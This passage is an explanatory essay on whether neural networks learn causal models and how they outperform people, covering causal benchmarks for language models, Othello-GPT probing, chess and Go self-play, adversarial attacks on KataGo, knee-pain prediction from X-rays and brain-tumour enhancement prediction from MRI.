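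In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues (2023) similarly conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. A model can learn that "smoking" and "causes cancer" go together in sentences just as it learns any other correlation between words. The conjecture is about what the models have learned, so it can be true even if many of their answers are correct and useful.

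To tell recitation from reasoning, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from memory. *CLADDER* contains more than 10,000 questions across Pearl's three levels, and a program that follows the rules of causal inference calculates the correct answers. For example, a model might have to reason about a drug that doctors give mostly to severe cases, when severity also affects recovery.

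| | Share given the drug | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases (half of patients) | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases (half of patients) | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| All patients, as observed | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| All patients, if doctors gave it to everybody or nobody | – | 70% | 60% |

The drug looks harmful in the records but helps both groups. To get the last row, one averages the recovery rates over all patients, whoever actually received the drug:

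P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here z is severity. The formula is correct only if treatment and recovery have no other common cause, which the question has to state. A model that just compares the observed rates will get the answer wrong. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) includes questions whose answers contradict common sense, to make recall even less useful.

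*METER* (2026) asks three questions about each of 4,145 short texts, so researchers can compare a model's answers at different levels of causal reasoning on the same facts. One question asks what causes what in the text, one asks how a new event would change the outcome, and one asks how the outcome would have changed if something in the past had been different. Each question has five possible answers, so random guessing gets about 20% right.

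Results on whether large models can reason causally are mixed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that these models had reached state-of-the-art accuracy on some causal benchmarks, but researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) reports that language models still struggle with counterfactual questions, and *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a "breakdown" in counterfactual reasoning. These failures matter in practice because people use counterfactuals to review clinical decisions and system failures, as *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

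*Better Think Thrice* attributes the weakness to training data that contain only factual questions and answers and so omit the counterfactual half of the problem. This is a simplification, since novels, history books and textbooks contain many counterfactuals. These studies also appeared before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the failures they found may not occur in the strongest current models.

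### Systems that act

A system that acts can produce the interventional data that a set of scans lacks. Reinforcement learning programs do this when they try actions and learn from the rewards. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but in his view it cannot infer anything about a move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has only tried separately.

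*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network could learn to experiment just by studying someone else's experiments. The simulated world had five variables, A to E, with different causal links in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The network learned only by imitating records of the expert and took no actions during training.

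In the training episodes, the variable D never influenced the variable E, even indirectly, although the two could correlate through a confounder. In the test episodes, D was on the strongest causal path to E. The network carried out its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of four simpler strategies, including two that used only correlations. Further tests showed that the network had to intervene to succeed.

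Passive training can teach a network how to discover causes, though the network gets its evidence about any particular cause from its own actions. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word, could also extend such strategies to new cases when its prompt included examples of experiments with explanations. The tests used small worlds in which every relevant variable was visible and the network could set each one. Because it could test each variable before choosing, the result doesn't contradict Pearl's point about untried moves.

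### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, approached the question from the other end. They asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the expected success of the best possible policy and that of the agent. They prove that an agent with low regret across a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its architecture or training. The proof rests on these assumptions:

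- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. Diagnosis fits this condition, but treatment usually does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The environment's variables include every common cause of any two of them, and each has a finite number of possible values. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent does well under all local interventions on these variables and all random mixtures of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value.

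The proof also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the outcome varies but not its average.

The deposit example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose a clinic must decide whether to refer patients to a specialist before scanning anybody. Referral is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 0.4, and a share p of the patients has taken the drug that prevents the deposit. If the deposit causes the disease, the chance of disease is 0.5 − 0.3p, so the best policy is to stop referring patients once p exceeds one third. If the disease causes the deposit, the chance stays at 0.5 and the best policy is to refer everybody, whatever the value of p.

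An observer who sees only the referrals can therefore work out the causal direction. If the observer also knows the original disease rate of 50%, they can calculate from the switching point that the rate without deposits is 20%. If the agent is imperfect, the observer recovers a slightly wrong model. Suppose referring a sick patient gains 0.6 and referring a healthy one loses 0.4. An agent that switches late, at p = 0.4, has a regret of at most 0.02, and the observer would infer a rate of 25% instead of 20%. Richens and Everitt's proof similarly works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing.

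"Learned a causal model" here means that somebody could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The network does not have to store it as a separate diagram. The theorem assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that succeeds without being told must have learned at least as much.

The result supports Pearl's view that reliable adaptation requires causal knowledge, but it also means that training by curve fitting does not rule out such knowledge. The result does not guarantee that any existing network has this knowledge. The pneumonia network that did worse on X-rays from Indiana, for example, did not adapt well even to one new hospital. Training also cannot produce a causal model that the data leave undetermined. Richens and Everitt point out that training a network only on pairs of inputs and labels involves a hidden causal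 discovery problem, which cannot be solved without further data or assumptions.

They expected the theorem to extend to decisions that change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

### A board inside a network

Researchers can investigate what a particular network has learned by looking at its representations. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on written records of the board game Othello. It learned to predict the next move without ever seeing a board or the rules, and its predictions were nearly always legal. This is difficult because one move can flip several of the opponent's discs. The network might have learned superficial patterns in the move sequences, or it might have kept track of the board.

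*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict something from a network's representation. Each of the 64 squares had its own probe, trained to tell whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were accurate, but linear probes, which use only weighted sums, did poorly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead. The network encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t is +1. This is the same kind of product as in the two-pixel edge detector, and it explains why linear probes for black and white did poorly.

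A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore edited the representation during a game, for example by shifting one square from the "yours" direction towards the "mine" direction. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. According to Richens and Everitt, this worked even for boards outside the range of the training games.

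*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method because of weaknesses in the earlier work. It matched the representations of several language models to positions on the board without using examples of correct matches. In some cases, all the models reached up to 99% accuracy.

The editing experiments are strong evidence against the claim that such a network contains only correlations between moves. The network was trained on ordinary next-move prediction, yet it formed a latent feature that matches a real latent variable and causally affects its output. However, the 2023 study also found hints that separate mechanisms predict legal moves late in the game, so the network's representation of the board may not explain every prediction.

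Othello is also an easy case for learning causes. The moves completely determine the board, and their order shows which event came first. Scans taken at a single moment lack both advantages, so a network could represent both the deposit and the disease accurately without any information about which causes the other.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

By 2026, language models were solving problems that seem very different from matching patterns in text. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). These problems usually take many dependent steps, and one wrong step can ruin the answer. The score is hard to explain if the model has learned only which answers tend to go with which words.

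The training signal may still have been only correlational, since training can build up a general method from many small corrections. The score is also weak evidence about causal conclusions. A mathematical problem supplies its own premises, but the table of deposits and diseases lacks the information needed to choose between the two explanations, so even a perfect mathematician would ask for a trial.

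The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, doubts that success in mathematics is strong evidence of ability in other fields, because most practical problems lack the automatic checks that mathematics offers. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) responded to a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or merely a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs. Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure or the failure rate.

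The ARC-AGI-3 test is more relevant to causes because a system has to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments and work out how they behave. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI-specific features and 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the model wrote down compact symbolic descriptions of an environment, including what each control did.

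This is evidence that a language model can learn from its own interventions. But the environments are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A doctor who gives a drug to one patient and sees an improvement can't be as sure that the drug caused it. The foundation cautions that these puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

### What the sceptics now dispute

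Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, accepts that language models are very useful for writing code. But he says they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He argues that they are built around language, while data from cameras and sensors are messier and harder to predict. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models" that learn from such data and predict the consequences of actions. LeCun therefore objects to what language models learn from and what they predict, but he does not claim that learning from data can never produce a model of causes.

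Marcus has somewhat changed his view. In October 2025 he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators", in a talk covered by R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. When Astra came out, he granted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He now thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Robustness is also the condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem, and a high score on a fixed set of puzzles does not establish it. To test it, researchers would have to change the environment in many known ways and check whether the system's decisions change as they should.

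## How learned features lead to performance above human level

A feature can give a network an advantage over people without reflecting a cause. For example, a network can predict how much pain a patient will report using any statistical dependence that holds for new patients. Networks have outperformed people by learning from labels that do not rely on expert opinion, adding up many weak cues, averaging out the mistakes of many people, using very large numbers of cases, and producing their own new data.

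### Labels from outside human judgement

Suppose radiologists always overlook a faint shadow that marks early disease. A network trained on their diagnoses will make the same mistake, because X-rays with the shadow are labelled healthy. If the labels come from biopsies instead, the shadow correlates with disease, and the network learns to give it more weight. The network and the images are the same in both cases, but training on diagnoses limits the network to what radiologists collectively recognise.

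Other labels of this kind include a diagnosis made years later, a patient's own report, and a second scan that shows how much a tumour brightens after an injection of contrast agent.

Emma Pierson and colleagues used patients' reports of knee pain. Radiologists usually grade the severity of osteoarthritis, a joint disease, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the scale, which is based on decades-old studies of white British patients, might miss some of the damage inside the knee.

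Answering this question required X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain. These are much harder to find than X-rays with radiologists' readings, which every hospital stores, according to National Academies slides on the study. Pierson and colleagues trained their network on about 25,000 such pairs from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. A questionnaire scored pain from 0 to 100.

| | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
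|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap in pain after adjustment (10.6 points before) | 9.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Share of the gap accounted for | 9% | 43% |

The result suggests that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, where knowing a patient's race could not have helped. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the network recognised patients' race from the X-rays, which other networks can do, and predicted pain from that.

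The result depended on which patients were in the training data as well as on the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's score accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. When they used diverse training sets of the same size, the score accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The network still learned from expert opinion, because its loss also rewarded it for predicting the grade and 18 other signs that radiologists had scored. These extra labels guided it towards medically relevant features without limiting it to them.

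The radiologists' grade describes visible damage to the joint, and nobody asked them to predict pain, so the study does not show that they are bad at it. The network left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, and Pierson and colleagues could not determine which features of the knee it used. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* reports on a different network, which separated painful from painless knees on MRI scans with an AUC of 0.808. Most of the regions that its saliency maps linked to pain showed a more familiar feature, effusion synovitis, which is an inflammation of the joint lining with a build-up of fluid.

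### Many weak cues

A network can also do well without any single strong cue, as with the 10,000 faint pixels that together distinguished cats from dogs. Suppose a scan contains n cues, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both sick and healthy people. Each cue's average is higher in sick people by a small amount d, called the standardised difference.

If the cues are independent, adding them up makes the difference between the groups n times as large, but the standard deviation only √n times as large. The standardised difference of the sum is therefore

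D = nd/√n = d√n

The difference in score between a random sick person and a random healthy one has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(D/√2) = Φ(d√n/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve lies below z.

Cues in a real image are rarely independent. If every two cues have a correlation of ρ within each group, the formula becomes

D = d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

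The table shows the AUC for d = 0.1.

| Number of cues | Independent cues | Cues with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Limit for very many | 1 | 0.76 |

A thousand cues that are each almost useless can together give a nearly perfect ranking. People are unlikely to match this, because they have little reason to learn a cue with an AUC of 0.53 and cannot weigh a thousand of them at once.

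However, even a tiny correlation between the noise in different cues removes most of the benefit, because adding the cues together cancels out only the noise they don't share. With a correlation of 0.01, any number of such cues gives no more information than 100 independent ones. In an X-ray, a slightly longer exposure can change the brightness of thousands of pixels together. If something else in the image reveals the exposure, a network can partly correct for it by subtracting its effect.

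Some evidence suggests that real networks combine cues in this way. Pierson and colleagues could explain 73% of the variation in their network's scores using the grade and other signs that radiologists record. So much of what the network extracted was already familiar to radiologists, but the network weighted it to predict pain. The remaining 27% came from features that radiologists do not score or from more complicated combinations of those they do.

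The networks of Gichoya and colleagues still recognised race in heavily degraded X-rays. Many weak cues could also explain this result, but so could a few strong cues that appear at several levels of detail.

### Averaging out people's mistakes

A network trained on human labels can become more accurate than the people who supplied them. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Training a network on labels from many people can reduce the effect of individual mistakes in a similar way.

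Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, whose database for the period held about a billion games. Each network learned only from games by players below a certain rating. It received the moves as text, without the board or the rules, and nothing in the data marked a move as good or bad.

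Such a network learns how often players choose each move in a given position. A setting called temperature determines how it chooses a move from these frequencies. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the players did. Close to 0, it nearly always plays the most common move.

At a temperature of 1, a network that imitates players cannot beat the best of them. Its move probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected success is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. A low temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Three invented positions show when this helps.

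| Position | Players who choose the best move | Most common mistake | Best move at temperature 1 | Best move near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are scattered | 40% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| One player in five knows the answer, the rest pick at random from 20 moves | 24% | 4% | 24% | 100% |
| Most players fall for the same trap | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the second position, voting selects the best move even though most players don't know what it is. In the third, voting makes the result worse because the players share the same mistake.

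The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues estimated these ratings from 300 games per network against the chess program Stockfish. For the network trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, but the estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

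A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes do not explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger group's moves were less varied in common positions, which supports this explanation but does not prove it, since the groups also differed in other ways.

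A rating of 1500 is far below a chess master's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. The best move wins the vote only if enough players already choose it.

### More cases than a career allows

In the calculation with weak cues, the network already knew that every cue deserved the same positive weight. In practice, it has to learn the weights from examples. Suppose it studies m sick and m healthy people, and weights each cue by the difference it observes between the two groups. Each weight is then d plus a random error with a standard deviation of √(2/m), and the combined difference falls to about

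D = √n d² / √(d² + 2/m)

For 1,000 independent cues with d = 0.1, this gives the following results.

| People studied in each group | Typical error in each weight | AUC on new people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.99 |

With 200 people in each group, the error in a typical weight is as large as the real difference. A researcher who examined the cues one by one could not be confident about most of them, but together the cues rank new people well. A typical cue needs about 800 people in each group to stand out from chance by two standard errors.

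Experts also see many cases. A radiologist who reads 50 X-rays a day, 220 days a year, reads 330,000 in 30 years, about 13 times as many as Pierson and colleagues used to train their network. The number of images therefore cannot explain the network's advantage. But radiologists rarely learn how much pain each patient was in, and nobody can remember a thousand faint differences across so many images. Other networks do train on more images than an expert sees in a career. Poplin and colleagues, for example, trained their retina network on nearly 1.8 million.

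Protein structure is a clearer example of a pattern that shows up only in a large collection. A protein is a chain of residues, each of which is one of 20 amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape in which residues far apart along the chain may touch. If a mutation changes one of two touching residues, a matching change in the other can preserve the shape, so the two positions tend to change together over millions of years.

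Biologists can look for such pairs by lining up the sequences of related proteins from many species, with one row per protein and one column per position. For a protein with 100 positions, there are 4,950 pairs of columns, and each pair has 400 combinations of amino acids. That makes nearly two million frequencies, which a person could not estimate by eye and a computer would have difficulty estimating from only a few sequences.

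Counting the correlations is not enough, because they also spread indirectly. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will correlate even if they are far apart. In a simplified example, each position has a single numerical value, A–B and B–C are in contact, and so is a separate pair, D–E. The partial correlation of two positions is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the others. For A and C, it is

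(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

where r_AC is the ordinary correlation between A and C.

| Pair | In contact | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| B–C | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| A–C | No | 0.36 | 0 |
| D–E | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

By ordinary correlation, the false pair A–C ranks above the true contact D–E. The partial correlation puts them in the right order.

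*Prediction of Structures and Interactions from Genome Information* (Miyazawa, 2017) reports that fewer than 20% of predicted contacts were typically correct before the eleventh round of CASP, a regular test of structure prediction methods. Separating direct from indirect correlations then improved predictions so much that researchers could build accurate models of large proteins from them. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (2011) describes one of the methods behind this advance, which used sequences alone to recover the overall pattern of contacts for most of the protein domains examined.

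*Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) explains that such methods fit one model to all positions at once, whereas a simple correlation measures each pair separately. *Model-Free Inference for Characterizing Protein Mutations through a Coevolutionary Lens* (2026) refines the approach with a partial correlation designed for amino acids, which are categories rather than numbers, and reports better contact predictions.

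Direct-coupling analysis is a statistical model, not a deep network, but it also relies on faint dependences across many examples. Its successes show that a strong correlation can be less informative than a weaker one. A direct link does not always mean contact within a single fold, since the 2011 study also found links that came from a protein's alternative shapes, from molecules that bind to it, and from contacts between separate copies of the protein.

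### Self-play and search

All the advantages described so far depend on data that already exist. Programs for the board game Go can produce their own. KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied it, learns by repeating the following cycle:

1. A network looks at the position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
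2. A search program explores the promising moves and the possible replies, using the network to judge the positions it reaches. This produces better move probabilities.
3. The program chooses a move on that basis and continues playing against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimate of winning towards the actual result.

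For example, the network might give one move a probability of 60% and another 40%. If the search finds that the first move loses a large group of stones a few turns later, the new target might be 10% and 90%. The network learns to predict without a search what previously took a search to find, and the next search starts from a better network.

Learning to play Go therefore involves more than extracting correlations. In step 4, the network learns through ordinary training which features of a position go with winning. But the search calculates the consequences of moves from the rules, and the program chooses which games to add to the data. In Pearl's terms, the program can intervene any number of times in a world whose rules it has been given. The labels don't depend on human opinion, because the rules determine who won.

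KataGo's network and its search both contribute to its strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, they consider it much stronger than the best human players. Self-play can also lead to ideas that are new to people. Researchers showed this by teaching grandmasters chess concepts from a self-taught program.

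This method needs an accurate simulator that takes little compute, and a clear result. Go has both, but nobody can simulate knees well enough to generate a million new patients and determine how much pain each one feels.

### What a fair comparison needs

Besides matched cases and a task that the people have had reason to learn, a fair comparison needs two things:

- **The same inputs.** A radiologist who sees a reduced image on an ordinary screen is at a disadvantage against a network that gets the full file. A doctor who can also read the patient's notes has an advantage.
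- **An independent truth.** If the correct answer is a panel's opinion, nobody can demonstrate that a network is better than the panel.

Small differences in a test can change its result. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined an earlier finding that people and networks differ in how they recognise objects. The difference disappeared when they made the conditions more equal. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the experiment involved cropping images further and further, and giving people and machines the same few training examples does not make them equal, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to any test.

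Whether a network performs above human level also depends on the human benchmark. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) notes that researchers sometimes define "human-level" as the average accuracy of the people tested. Beating that average is easier than beating the best person or a group. A network that is right 85% of the time would outperform each of the three radiologists in the earlier example but lose to their majority vote. A network and a person with equal accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes.

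ImageNet was once the standard example of a neural network outperforming people. It meets the conditions poorly, because people supplied the labels and many of the categories are fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, that most people never learn. Wang and colleagues wrote in a 2022 study that image classifiers sometimes, but not consistently, surpassed human performance.

The table applies the four conditions to more informative cases.

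| | Same inputs | Familiar task | Matched cases | Independent truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs (Delavari and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pain from knee X-rays (Pierson and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, from patients' reports |
| Chess networks trained on weaker players | No, text only | Yes | No, different opponents | Yes |
| Go programs against professionals | Yes | Yes | Yes, the same games | Yes |

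The strongest evidence comes from Go. The program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo later beat ELF OpenGo.

### How Go programs lost to simple strategies

Even a fair comparison measures a program's performance only against the kind of play that occurs in it. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million.

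The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

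A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, suggested that the weakness comes from the training data. Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so the network trains on few examples of them, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough. Self-play generates an enormous number of games, but the players in all of them have the same habits. If neither side tries to build or attack a ring, training is unlikely to produce a feature for one.

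In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already introduced, was to start a small share of the self-play games from positions with such rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some people had suspected that KataGo was vulnerable because its convolutional network works mainly with small neighbourhoods.

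All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
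| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, and new attacks became harder to find and less reliable when the program searched further. In *Beyond the Board*, the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version drops from 65% to 27% when KataGo searches 65,536 positions per move. But practice against known attacks did not protect the program against variations that a human player would have handled easily.

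In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer says that the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless in ordinary games, and that the network's estimates stay the same when the rule changes. The network appears to have learned a correlation that nearly always holds and missed the exception.

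The vision transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are probably not to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents as strong as itself may never explore the strategies that would expose its weaknesses. The latest version they tested is from May 2024, and newer ones may be better protected. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks could eventually make a Go program secure, but this would take a lot of computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

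## What networks predict from MRI scans that radiologists cannot

Unlike a Go program, a medical network must get any advantage over people from existing images. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could allow such an advantage because a single examination produces several types of image of the same tissue, which radiologists compare by eye, slice by slice.

### How an MRI scan arises

An MRI scanner surrounds the body with a strong magnetic field, which lines up a small share of the hydrogen nuclei in water and fat. A radio pulse tips these nuclei out of line, and they give off a faint radio signal as they realign. Weaker magnetic fields that vary across the body let a computer work out how much of the signal came from each voxel.

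The signal depends on how much hydrogen the tissue contains (PD, for proton density) and on two recovery times. T1 measures how quickly the nuclei line up with the field again, and T2 how quickly they fall out of step with one another. For a common type of scan, the spin echo,

signal = k × PD × (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

The operator chooses TR, the time between pulses, and TE, the delay before the measurement. A short TR and TE give a T1-weighted image, in which differences in T1 dominate, and a long TR and TE give a T2-weighted image. The factor k depends on the scanner and its settings.

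Suppose normal tissue has a T1 of 900 milliseconds and a T2 of 80, while a lesion (an area of damage) has a T1 of 1,200 and a T2 of 100. With equal PD and k = 1, the formula gives these values.

| Image | Normal tissue | Lesion | Lesion compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted (TR 500, TE 15) | 0.353 | 0.293 | 17% darker |
| T2-weighted (TR 4,000, TE 90) | 0.321 | 0.392 | 22% brighter |
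| First image divided by second | 1.10 | 0.75 | 32% lower |

*UNISELF*, a paper on software for outlining lesions, describes the same pattern in multiple sclerosis, where damaged white matter looks dark on T1-weighted images and bright on T2-weighted ones. Because the two changes go in opposite directions, dividing one image by the other makes the lesion stand out more. A network that receives both images can learn to combine them in a similar way. FLAIR, a third common type, is a T2-weighted image that suppresses the bright signal from the fluid around the brain.

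Because of the factor k, MRI intensities have no fixed scale. A value of 300 may correspond to white matter on one scanner and grey matter on another, so intensities are informative about tissue mainly when compared within the same examination. The overall pattern of brightness and noise can also reveal which scanner took the image, so a network could use it as a shortcut feature.

The scans are also large. Those in *A Robust Dual-Stage Learning-Based Pipeline for Multiclass Segmentation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions* measure 160 × 256 × 236 voxels, or about 9.7 million values for one image type.

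### Predicting what a contrast agent would show

Radiologists usually examine a brain tumour a second time after injecting gadolinium, a contrast agent. Gadolinium leaks into tissue where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, and that tissue "enhances", or appears brighter, on a T1-weighted image. Some patients cannot have the injection because of an allergy or kidney disease, and doctors prefer to limit it in children.

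Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, tested whether a network could predict enhancement from the images taken before the contrast injection. They assembled 11,089 examinations of 8,548 patients from ten collections in Europe, North America and Africa. Each examination had an outline of the enhancing tumour, based on all the images, including the one with contrast. These outlines served as the labels, but the network received only the T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images. The radiologists in the later comparison did not see the contrast scan either.

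The researchers trained the network to assign each voxel to one of four classes: outside the brain, normal brain, abnormal tissue that does not enhance, and enhancing tumour. They tested it on 1,109 held-out examinations, none from patients in the training set. An examination counted as predicted enhancement if the network gave any voxel a probability above 0.5 of being enhancing tumour. The network correctly classified 91.5% of the 992 examinations with enhancement and 74.4% of the 117 without, a balanced accuracy of 83.0%.

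Eleven experienced radiologists then tried the same task. Each saw 100 of the held-back examinations, half of them enhancing, without a time limit. Together they covered 564 different examinations, and the researchers took the majority vote for each one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| On the same 564 examinations | Network | Radiologists' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumours found, out of 447 | 412 (92.2%) | 347 (77.6%) |
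| Cases without enhancement cleared, out of 117 | 87 (74.4%) | 77 (65.8%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 83.3% | 71.7% |

The network and the radiologists' vote disagreed on 143 examinations, and the network was right in 109 of them. The network was better mainly at detecting enhancement. When the tumour enhanced, the network alone was right in 79 examinations and the radiologists alone in 14. When it did not, the network alone was right in 30 and the radiologists alone in 20, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

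Most cases had fewer readers than "majority vote" implies. The radiologists gave 550 answers on the 447 enhancing examinations, or 1.2 per examination, so the vote on these was usually one person's opinion. Examinations without enhancement averaged 4.7 readers. Single readers had an average balanced accuracy of 69.8%, and a full panel of eleven on every case might have beaten 71.7%.

The researchers correctly told each reader that about half of their 100 cases would enhance. The network had learned from collections in which most tumours enhance, so it may have had a lower threshold for answering "yes". The AUC does not depend on that threshold, and in a follow-up with the same readers it was 0.908 for the network and 0.729 for the average radiologist, so a difference in thresholds cannot explain the gap.

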